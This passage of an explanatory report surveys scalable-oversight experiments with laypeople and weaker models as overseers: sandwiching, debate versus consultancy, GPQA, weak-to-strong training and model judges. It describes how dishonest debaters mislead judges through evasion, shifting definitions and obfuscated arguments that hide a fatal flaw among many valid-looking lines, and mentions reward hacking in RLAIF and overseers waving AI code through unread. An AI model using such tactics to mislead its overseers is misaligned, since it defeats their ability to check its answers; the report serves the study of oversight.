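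The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 changes in early 2025, 310 arrived in the same length of time a year later. If the percentages cover the same months as these volumes, the number of changes with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

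As the number of changes to review grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes attributed to AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance. A three-minute limit on each item doesn't reproduce this behaviour, because it prevents people from choosing what to read closely and what to let through. A more realistic experiment would give overseers a pile of work with a single deadline, plant errors in some of the items, and record which ones they chose to examine.

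The company's records cannot show how many errors got through, and nobody checked the approved changes against an answer key. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they note that reversals miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) could check the answers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, but their three studies had only 12 people each. Participants supervised an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps. In the first study they ran three tasks at once, because people who use such agents expect to do something else while the agent works. Many found the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. In runs that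 finished without a technical failure or timeout, person and agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the record, which listed three items, but the browser showed only two in the cart.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An overloaded organisation would probably use the time saved to approve more work.

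## Choosing overseers without expertise

Unlike a hurried reader, who knows there is more of the story to read, a person with no training in a subject often cannot tell what they are missing. They lack both the facts and the concepts specialists use to make sense of them, and they may misunderstand a question without realising it. Recruiting laypeople therefore reproduces several of a real overseer's gaps at once, and some researchers have preferred it to the other handicaps.

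In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they made this choice at OpenAI in 2019. They had tried hiding a text from the judge but settled on physics problems, partly because these require concepts that laypeople find unfamiliar and confusing. They also saw a direct parallel with training. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to give careful, correct ones. Human ratings would create the same incentive for a model that knew more physics than anyone. A method that let laypeople get honest answers from experts might therefore also work for training such a model.

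### Experts debating before laypeople

The liar won Irving and Askell's first informal debate, in which the lay judge misread a question about P and BPP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP is the class it can solve quickly if it may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the debaters could show the judge short extracts from mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question directly. The researchers wanted a transcript to show other laypeople, without hesitations or changes of tone as clues, so the judge said very little. The honest expert therefore had little chance to notice the misunderstanding. It could hardly have arisen with a question about a short story, but even understanding a question in complexity theory takes some expertise.

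The OpenAI team ran many more debates, with questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

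The debates fell short of this. The first judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who hurried through the task. The researchers then found very intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Barnes and colleagues gave no accuracy figures because they had decided to fix each failure as they found it instead of collecting statistics, so their account shows which tricks can work on a lay judge but not how often they do.

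One of the dishonest debater's tricks was to evade awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones to change the subject. The team responded with a stricter format, in which each side made a few short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. The judge then had to decide only the last and narrowest disagreement.

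The stricter format made a second trick more effective. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water than before but doesn't make the tub overflow, or the ice and air together, whose displacement would make the tub overflow if it increased, but it doesn't. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The honest debater had to explain this in 250 characters to someone who was not sure what displacement was.

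The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question an earlier copy of the opponent. That copy had no record of the later debate, so it could not adjust its definition to fit. With AI systems, this only requires saving a copy. For human debaters, who cannot be copied, the researchers proposed several substitutes, including a teammate who had read only the early part of the debate and answered on the debater's behalf.

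### Arguments too long to check

Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, but the researchers then ran into a problem they could not solve. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The construction is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks some statement A that, as far as either side can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

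(1) A is true.

(2) If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. The honest debater knows that one line is wrong but not which. When asked to defend either line, the dishonest debater splits it in two in the same way, using another statement that is as likely to be true as false. That makes four lines, one of them wrong. After ten rounds of splitting there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines, and still only one is wrong. A judge who checks one line at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the error, and one who checks a hundred different lines has about a 10 per cent chance.

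An honest expert may need a long argument, just as a dishonest one may, and the judge can't easily tell the two arguments apart. Every line the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every line in the dishonest one. The honest debater can say only that the dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

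Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes, which are extremely hard to recover. The honest debater uses a test that shows the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and after enough rounds would have factored the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to succeed, since an honest debater could probably explain that applying the test is much easier than finding factors. They use it only to show why a debater may be unable to locate a flaw that must exist.

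In physics, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a claim that sounds like an honest expert's and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. Each claim the opponent cannot refute becomes a premise for the next step. After many steps, the debater will probably have several false premises and can use them to support almost anything. The researchers found they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

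The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final statement was whether it was certain or about 96 per cent likely, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a point to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only 74 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.99³⁰). At 96 per cent per step, the figure is 29 per cent.

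Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the judge's missing concepts. A physicist can be justifiably confident of an answer because a familiar concept makes the argument short, and may trust that concept after long experience with similar problems. When explaining the answer to a layperson, the physicist has to spell out everything the concept contains, and the resulting argument may be too long for the physicist to spot an error in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems: an argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge, but too long for the AI to write out in a form that a human can judge. Splitting the argument into smaller questions, an obvious solution, gives a dishonest debater the opportunity to obfuscate.

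The evidence for this problem comes from one small group, whose members had not systematically checked whether other physicists could find the flaws in their arguments. Theorists have since designed debate rules that avoid the problem under certain assumptions, including that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the conclusion. But an experiment with a hidden story would probably never have revealed the problem, because a few quotations in everyday English usually settle the question.

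### GPQA and the loss of the expert reference

The OpenAI team had only a few physics questions it was really happy with. A controlled experiment needs many more, and experts must be able to answer them while intelligent outsiders cannot, even with a search engine. In 2023, Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice science questions, for this purpose.

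On the whole set, experts in the relevant field answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34 per cent correctly, though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. This is one of the cleanest gaps in expertise anyone has produced, since the non-experts had time, tools and general ability.

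Most developers now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the subset contains only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. The human scores in the table come from the whole set, so they are only a rough guide to how people would do on the subset.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
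|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Whole set | 34% |
| Experts in the field | Whole set | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | Diamond | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Diamond | 53.8% |
| o1 | Diamond | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Diamond | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% |

The last score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The other models' scores come from Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new models. GPT-4o scored between the two groups of people, as sandwiching requires, but GPT-6 Astra scored far above the experts.

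The experiment can no longer go on as before, even with an answer key, because GPT-6 Astra gets only about seven of the 198 questions wrong. An overseer could score 96 per cent by copying all its answers, and could show skill at catching its errors only on those seven questions. The key itself may be wrong on some of them. Experts could once have settled such a dispute, but they get only about two-thirds of the questions right, so they are poorly placed to judge between the key and a model that gets nearly all of them right.

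Debate and consultancy experiments can use an old test for longer because the experimenter creates errors deliberately by telling the model which answer to defend. The results show how a judge copes with arguments for an answer the model would not have chosen, but not whether the judge would notice mistakes the model makes on its own, which are likely to be more convincing because the model failed to catch them too.

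Experimenters who want to study those mistakes need a new task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists four features of the classic tests: the questions are all text, the answers are easy to mark, an expert needs only hours, and experts do better than AI. It argues that a test which is still hard for current models must give up at least one of these features. Sandwiching needs experts who do better than the AI to serve as its reference, so the remaining options are tasks with pictures, tasks that take much longer, and work that is hard to mark. For work that is hard to mark, Epoch AI recommends using institutions in which people already judge one another's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked solutions by AI systems. Such marking is slow and expensive, and the new task may also soon become too easy. GPQA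 went from too hard for models to too easy within about three years.

Epoch also recommends problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check. An oversight experiment could use these problems and hide the program's result from the overseer until the end. The program would replace the expert reference, so the experiment would work even if the model were better than every expert. The tasks would be limited to fields like mathematics, where such programs exist and training would depend less on human overseers.

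### Advice that is usually right

A layperson using an AI system in an unfamiliar field usually sees its answer first and then has to decide whether to believe it. In most consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues instead studied overseers whose adviser was right on three questions out of four, and who knew that it was usually but not always right.

In their first experiment, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, with instructions based on the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's recruits. Half first read an argument for each of the two answers.

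Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In others, the person had chosen the right answer by mistake, already knew it, or had learned nothing useful. In 40, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. Laypeople therefore caught the model's error through questioning in about one in five of the 192 cases.

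Reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent against the other group's 69 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than the model's 75 per cent. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's errors, so another team would need to repeat it before anyone relied on it.

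People in the first experiment could not look anything up and spent only about seven minutes on each question. For the second, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and paid $17.50 per question. The freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check the answer. The list made no difference overall, as freelancers were right 73 per cent of the time with it and 74 per cent without it. Its questions may not have been good enough, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

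Their research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer in law or medicine usually contains many true statements. Someone who confirms five statements may feel that they have checked the answer, even though the error is in a sixth. A specialist would be more likely to know which statement the conclusion depends on.

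The same bias could affect an overseer who never asks the model for its opinion. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to find out whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' aims. The evaluator can guess what the model will say and already knows it is very capable, so they may begin the investigation half convinced.

### Laypeople who already have an opinion

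On many public questions, laypeople start with a firm belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps such people judge claims about COVID-19. They selected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They also selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and had relevant sources to cite. Each session had three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes. Judges said whether they thought the claim was true before and after the session.

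| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate did better than consultancy by about ten points. Most of the difference came from the judges with mainstream views, and among the sceptics it was too small to rule out chance. Debate mainly helped judges keep correct answers they already had. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started out right were still right at the end in only 49 per cent of cases. For judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5 per cent. They may have known what scientists generally think without knowing the evidence for a particular claim, and so had little to say to an adviser who cited studies. Rahman and colleagues point out that general beliefs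 can also mislead. A person who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

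The gain is small beside those in the reading experiments. If the experts who checked the claims count as 100 per cent right, debate recovered

(70.1 − 63.2) / (100 − 63.2) ≈ 19 per cent

of the gap, whereas Michael's judges, who could not see the story, recovered about 80 per cent. The debaters and questions were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a judge of a medical claim has to decide how much weight to give a study, and no quotation settles that as decisively as a line from a story settles what a character did.

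### Asking for software one could not write

All these overseers chose between answers to somebody else's question. People who ask an AI system to build something must also tell it what they want, and a layperson may not know which decisions to make. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, published in February 2026, deals with non-programmers who want a website. The user begins with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and the model has to produce a detailed specification.

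The researchers compared three ways of producing the specification. In the first, a coding tool wrote it straight from the request. In the second, the user and the model had an ordinary conversation. In the third, the researchers' own method, the model divided the project into a tree of small decisions and asked the user to choose between options or rank them. The user could also answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each decision, the model revised the remaining questions based on what it had learned. The researchers scored each method by the share of the user's requirements that appeared in the finished specification.

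| Model | Straight from the request | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 54 per cent, compares the tree with ordinary conversation for Gemini. Compared with no conversation, the improvement was 19 per cent for Gemini and under 4 per cent for Claude. With two of the three models, free conversation with the user produced a worse specification than no conversation. If that holds for real users, more human involvement does not always mean better oversight.

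Only one real user took part in the study, however. In the 37 main test cases, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert, and a third model did the scoring that the design assigns to an expert. The simulated user had a full list of the requirements and was told to behave like someone without expertise, whereas a real beginner has no such list. They may never have considered whether users should be able to delete their accounts, and may answer "don't care" to a question that will matter a lot to them later. The one real user, a hired non-expert, worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the specifications improved as this person answered more questions. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how other beginners would do. The researchers also didn't measure how well a professional developer would have done with the same tools, so we can't calculate what share of the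 gap the method recovered.

### Knowledge that is already in textbooks

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that other people have the knowledge a layperson lacks. Physicists understand buoyancy, lawyers know the rules of evidence, and the models learned about both from their writing. One of Recchia's Lojban questions offered two translations that differed by a single word, which a person could look up. Two of the ten participants who had only a search engine scored 90 and 88 per cent, better than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Someone supervising a system with concepts that no human has could not look those concepts up.

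Experiments with laypeople will also tend to make explanation look easier than it would be for a superhuman system. A model explaining displacement to a beginner can borrow from generations of teachers who have found out which examples work and where students go wrong. A model explaining a concept it had formed itself would have to invent the explanation, and no teacher could judge whether it was fair.

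The choice of questions can add to this bias. The OpenAI team once tried a question about the surprising behaviour of a slinky, the coiled-spring toy. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could argue only from experience. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a model that has learned from enormous amounts of data may often have no argument for its answer except that the data support it.

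In another respect, the experiments may be too pessimistic. The people who supervise advanced AI will probably be trained specialists, who may reason much better than crowdworkers do. Laypeople could therefore fail because of careless reading or weak logic, which real overseers would not share. Barnes and Christiano tried to separate these errors from a lack of expertise by accepting only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a test of attention and critical reasoning, and who also got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Recchia and colleagues likewise gave their participants several reasoning tests, but the scores predicted success only weakly. The best predictor, a test of skill with numbers, had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy.

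Specialists may not make better judges. Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to weigh an argument from knowledge of its subject, and mention evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. Nobody knows yet whether someone who judges debates well in one field will judge them well in another.

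Skilled people from a different field are probably the best recruits for such an experiment. A chemist judging a debate about contract law is used to following technical arguments and knows how it feels to be out of their depth, but has few of the relevant concepts. GPQA chose its non-experts this way, and their 34 per cent accuracy is hard to blame on carelessness. Skilled recruits cost far more than crowdworkers, and they can still consult a textbook unless the experimenter forbids it.

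## Putting a weaker model in the human's place

A sandwiching experiment with people usually takes several weeks. Researchers have to test many versions of the instructions, each question takes a person tens of minutes of hard thinking, and a reliable average requires many answers. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model as the non-expert. This is called "artificial sandwiching", a name from a 2022 proposal by a researcher who was planning experiments with people and whose colleagues kept asking whether a model could take the human's place.

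With a model as the overseer, testing a new method takes a few hours once the basic set-up works. Researchers also have more tasks to choose from, because a task only has to be too hard for the weaker model, not for an educated adult. In one example from the proposal, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones over MMLU questions. In another, a model that can read only a short stretch of text at a time has to answer a question about a long document by cross-examining a model that can read all of it. The weaker model must still be good enough to make a real attempt at the human's part.

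The proposal treated models as only a partial replacement for human overseers. Researchers who use models get no practice working with people, which they will need if people are to supervise real systems. They also learn nothing about the particular ways a person's aims can differ from an AI system's. And two versions of the same assistant may have no conflicting aims, in which case the weaker one should let the stronger one do the task.

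One early commenter thought the method missed the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting information about a person's wishes from the person to the AI system. A debate over a multiple-choice question doesn't require this, because the aim is to pick the right option. The commenter suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden instruction and seeing whether the large model could learn to serve it. DeepSeek-R1 later filled much the same role as the small model when it stood in for the non-programmer in the website experiment.

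### A hidden text or a weaker judge

Model judges are cheap, so researchers can use them to compare handicaps on a large scale. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024, using 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

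In three of the tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. These tasks were a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, QuALITY, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was handicapped only by being a weaker model. These were MMLU, the ordinary version of GPQA, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The ninth task used pictures, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could see, so that model had to both debate and judge, and the judge was as able as the debaters.

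The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the text if there was one.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

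Whether debate helped therefore depended on the kind of handicap. The advantage that Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY carried over to other hidden texts, but not reliably to judges who could see everything. Even on the hidden-text tasks, all the judges did best when the researchers gave them the text. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

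In another test, the consultant could argue for the answer it preferred. That answer was right for 88 per cent of the questions with hidden texts and 84 per cent of those without. Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the errors but accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mainly when the text was hidden.

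Some of the disappointing results may be due to the judges, not to debate. The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 that were about logic puzzles, the judge had made a mistake in its own reasoning, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debates than when they answered alone. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict usually made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models are unused to weighing two arguments because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly.

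In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), the DeepMind team said that the debaters' arguments seemed quite good and blamed the models' poor judging. The team planned to train model judges to be better proxies for human judges. This training needs good human verdicts to copy, so it cannot show how people would cope with debates that are too hard for them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a more specific explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether it was right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

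The gap between debater and judge in solving problems did not predict which pairs would benefit from a critic. The critic helped in one pair of Qwen models, where the debater solved 74 per cent of the programming problems and the judge 65 per cent, but not in another Qwen pair with a wider gap, where the figures were 65 and 52 per cent. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but the result is a good reason to measure how well the judge and the debaters each recognise wrong answers, as well as how well they solve problems.

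### People and models judging the same questions

All these judges were models, so the results do not show how people would have done. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and lab-grown embryo models. The human judges were 507 online participants without expertise in these topics.

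One topic was supersonic aircraft. A participant first said whether humans had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly at the speed of sound or faster. The participant then chose between two statements about the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it supported exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. One debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". After the debate, the participant chose again.

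People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy. The researchers also gave debates to models without telling them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
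| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Two other small open models also became less accurate. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

Only 92 of the 507 people judged these debates, and 80 judged consultancies. The rest took part in variations of the experiment. The final scores are less impressive than the rise. With 92 people, guessing could have produced the debate group's 57.6 per cent. That group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but the final gap could also be chance.

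Better evidence comes from who changed their minds. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right one abandoned it. If the debates had merely confused people, they would have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. This happened after consultancy, when 16 of 39 people switched from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

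Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it remains unclear whether people had learned something about the topic or only about the statement debated. Combining votes looked more promising. After the experiment, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room brought no further improvement.

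### Telling a model what to believe

The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so most of the models had little to learn from the debates. To make the judges more like uninformed people, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Judge holding the false general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
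|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The instruction lowered the models' initial accuracy to roughly that of people with the same false belief, or below it, but it did not make the models respond to arguments as people did. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change position if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledged that these instructions might conflict. A judge that kept its false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction, whereas a person who doubts that supersonic airliners existed has no such instruction to follow and no knowledge of Concorde to disregard.

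Other ways of assigning beliefs have had different effects. According to Carro and colleagues, when Rahman's team gave models personas, those models judged more accurately than either people or models without personas. If the result depends this much on the wording of a prompt, experimenters should try several wordings before drawing conclusions about people.

Several copies of a model are also a poor substitute for several people. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a mixture of true and false beliefs had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. But discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

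### How wide the gap was

Carro and colleagues discuss several ways to simulate a capability gap: hiding a text from the judge, choosing questions that need expert knowledge, using larger models as debaters than as judges, or letting only the debaters use tools or reason before they answer. In their own study, they relied on the participants' lack of expertise, the models' rankings in standard tests, and each judge's accuracy before the debate. They did not hide a text, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in many abilities at once, including reasoning and creativity.

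This last measurement is an improvement over assuming that a judge knows less than the debaters. But the researchers did not report how accurate the debater was. They argued that knowing the right answer is only part of a debater's job, because a debater assigned the false statement also needs to be persuasive. That is true, but it leaves the size of the gap between judge and debater unknown. A judge that is right 93 per cent of the time can be at most seven percentage points behind a perfect debater, while people who start at 41 per cent can be 59 points behind. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore partly between a wide gap and a narrow one, and the researchers accept that the narrow gap may explain some of the mixed results.

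They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters nor too far behind them. The small open models fit this pattern, since they were far behind and got worse. People fit it less well, because they presumably knew less about these topics than any of the models and still improved. One explanation is that people and small models lack different things. An adult who has never heard of mirror molecules can usually follow a short argument about them, while a small model may have read about them and still lose track of who has answered whom.

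The questions also limit what the study can show about either kind of judge. They required specialist facts but no long chain of reasoning, and no expert checked the statements. For example, the study counts as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Its truth depends on what counts as an organ, so a judge who rejected it might have had a good reason. Such cases affect people and models alike, but they make the absolute scores less reliable.

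### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weaker models have also stood in for people as trainers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and used those labels, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. They tested whether the larger model would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

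Burns and colleagues named two differences between this experiment and people training a superhuman model, both of which make the experiment easier. First, a superhuman model will probably know a lot about how people behave, so it may easily imitate its human trainers' errors. GPT-4 may not have known as much about a small model's errors, which may have made it easier to avoid copying them. Second, GPT-4 had already read human work as good as the tasks required. A superhuman model will have seen no examples of superhuman work by people, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out.

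The design did solve one practical problem by training the small model on correct answers, which gave it some knowledge of its own, as a human overseer would have. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommends the same rule for testing oversight methods, under which the experimenter may train the weaker model on some correct answers but must keep those answers from the other models.

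### When a model will do

A company may use its previous model to judge the next one during training. An experiment with a weaker model as judge then tests the real arrangement, and the judge is not standing in for a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had this case in mind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge a more capable Gemini model's solutions to mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than people, rates the outputs.) In some runs they weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They warned that the analogy with human supervisors is weaker, because the judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training data, and people supervising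 a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

If people will be the overseers in the final experiment, a weaker model is most useful for finding faults in the protocol before anyone pays participants. A few hours of trials can reveal that the instructions are ambiguous, that a judge can answer most of the questions without help, or that one side can win by writing more. These faults would usually spoil an experiment with people too.

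Researchers should hesitate to abandon a method because a model judge did badly with it. If Carro and colleagues had tried debate only with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they would have seen accuracy fall by six points and might never have tested it on people, whose accuracy rose by 16 points. Success with a model judge can be equally misleading, because people get tired, skip text and take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

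A model cannot replace people when the question is how people respond to an AI system. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that human raters checking facts did much better when they saw evidence that an AI system had gathered, but that adding the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy. Testing that display only on a model would not show whether people would react the same way.

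An experimenter who wants a model to do most of the judging can check how well it imitates people by having a small group of people judge some of the same debates. The experimenter should compare the judgments question by question, because a person and a model can both be right 75 per cent of the time and make entirely different mistakes. If the same arguments tend to mislead both, the experimenter can use the model to test many small changes to the protocol. The experimenter should repeat the check with people whenever the debaters or the type of question changes, since a more persuasive debater may find a weakness that only one of the two judges has.

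## Giving the model a reason and the skill to mislead

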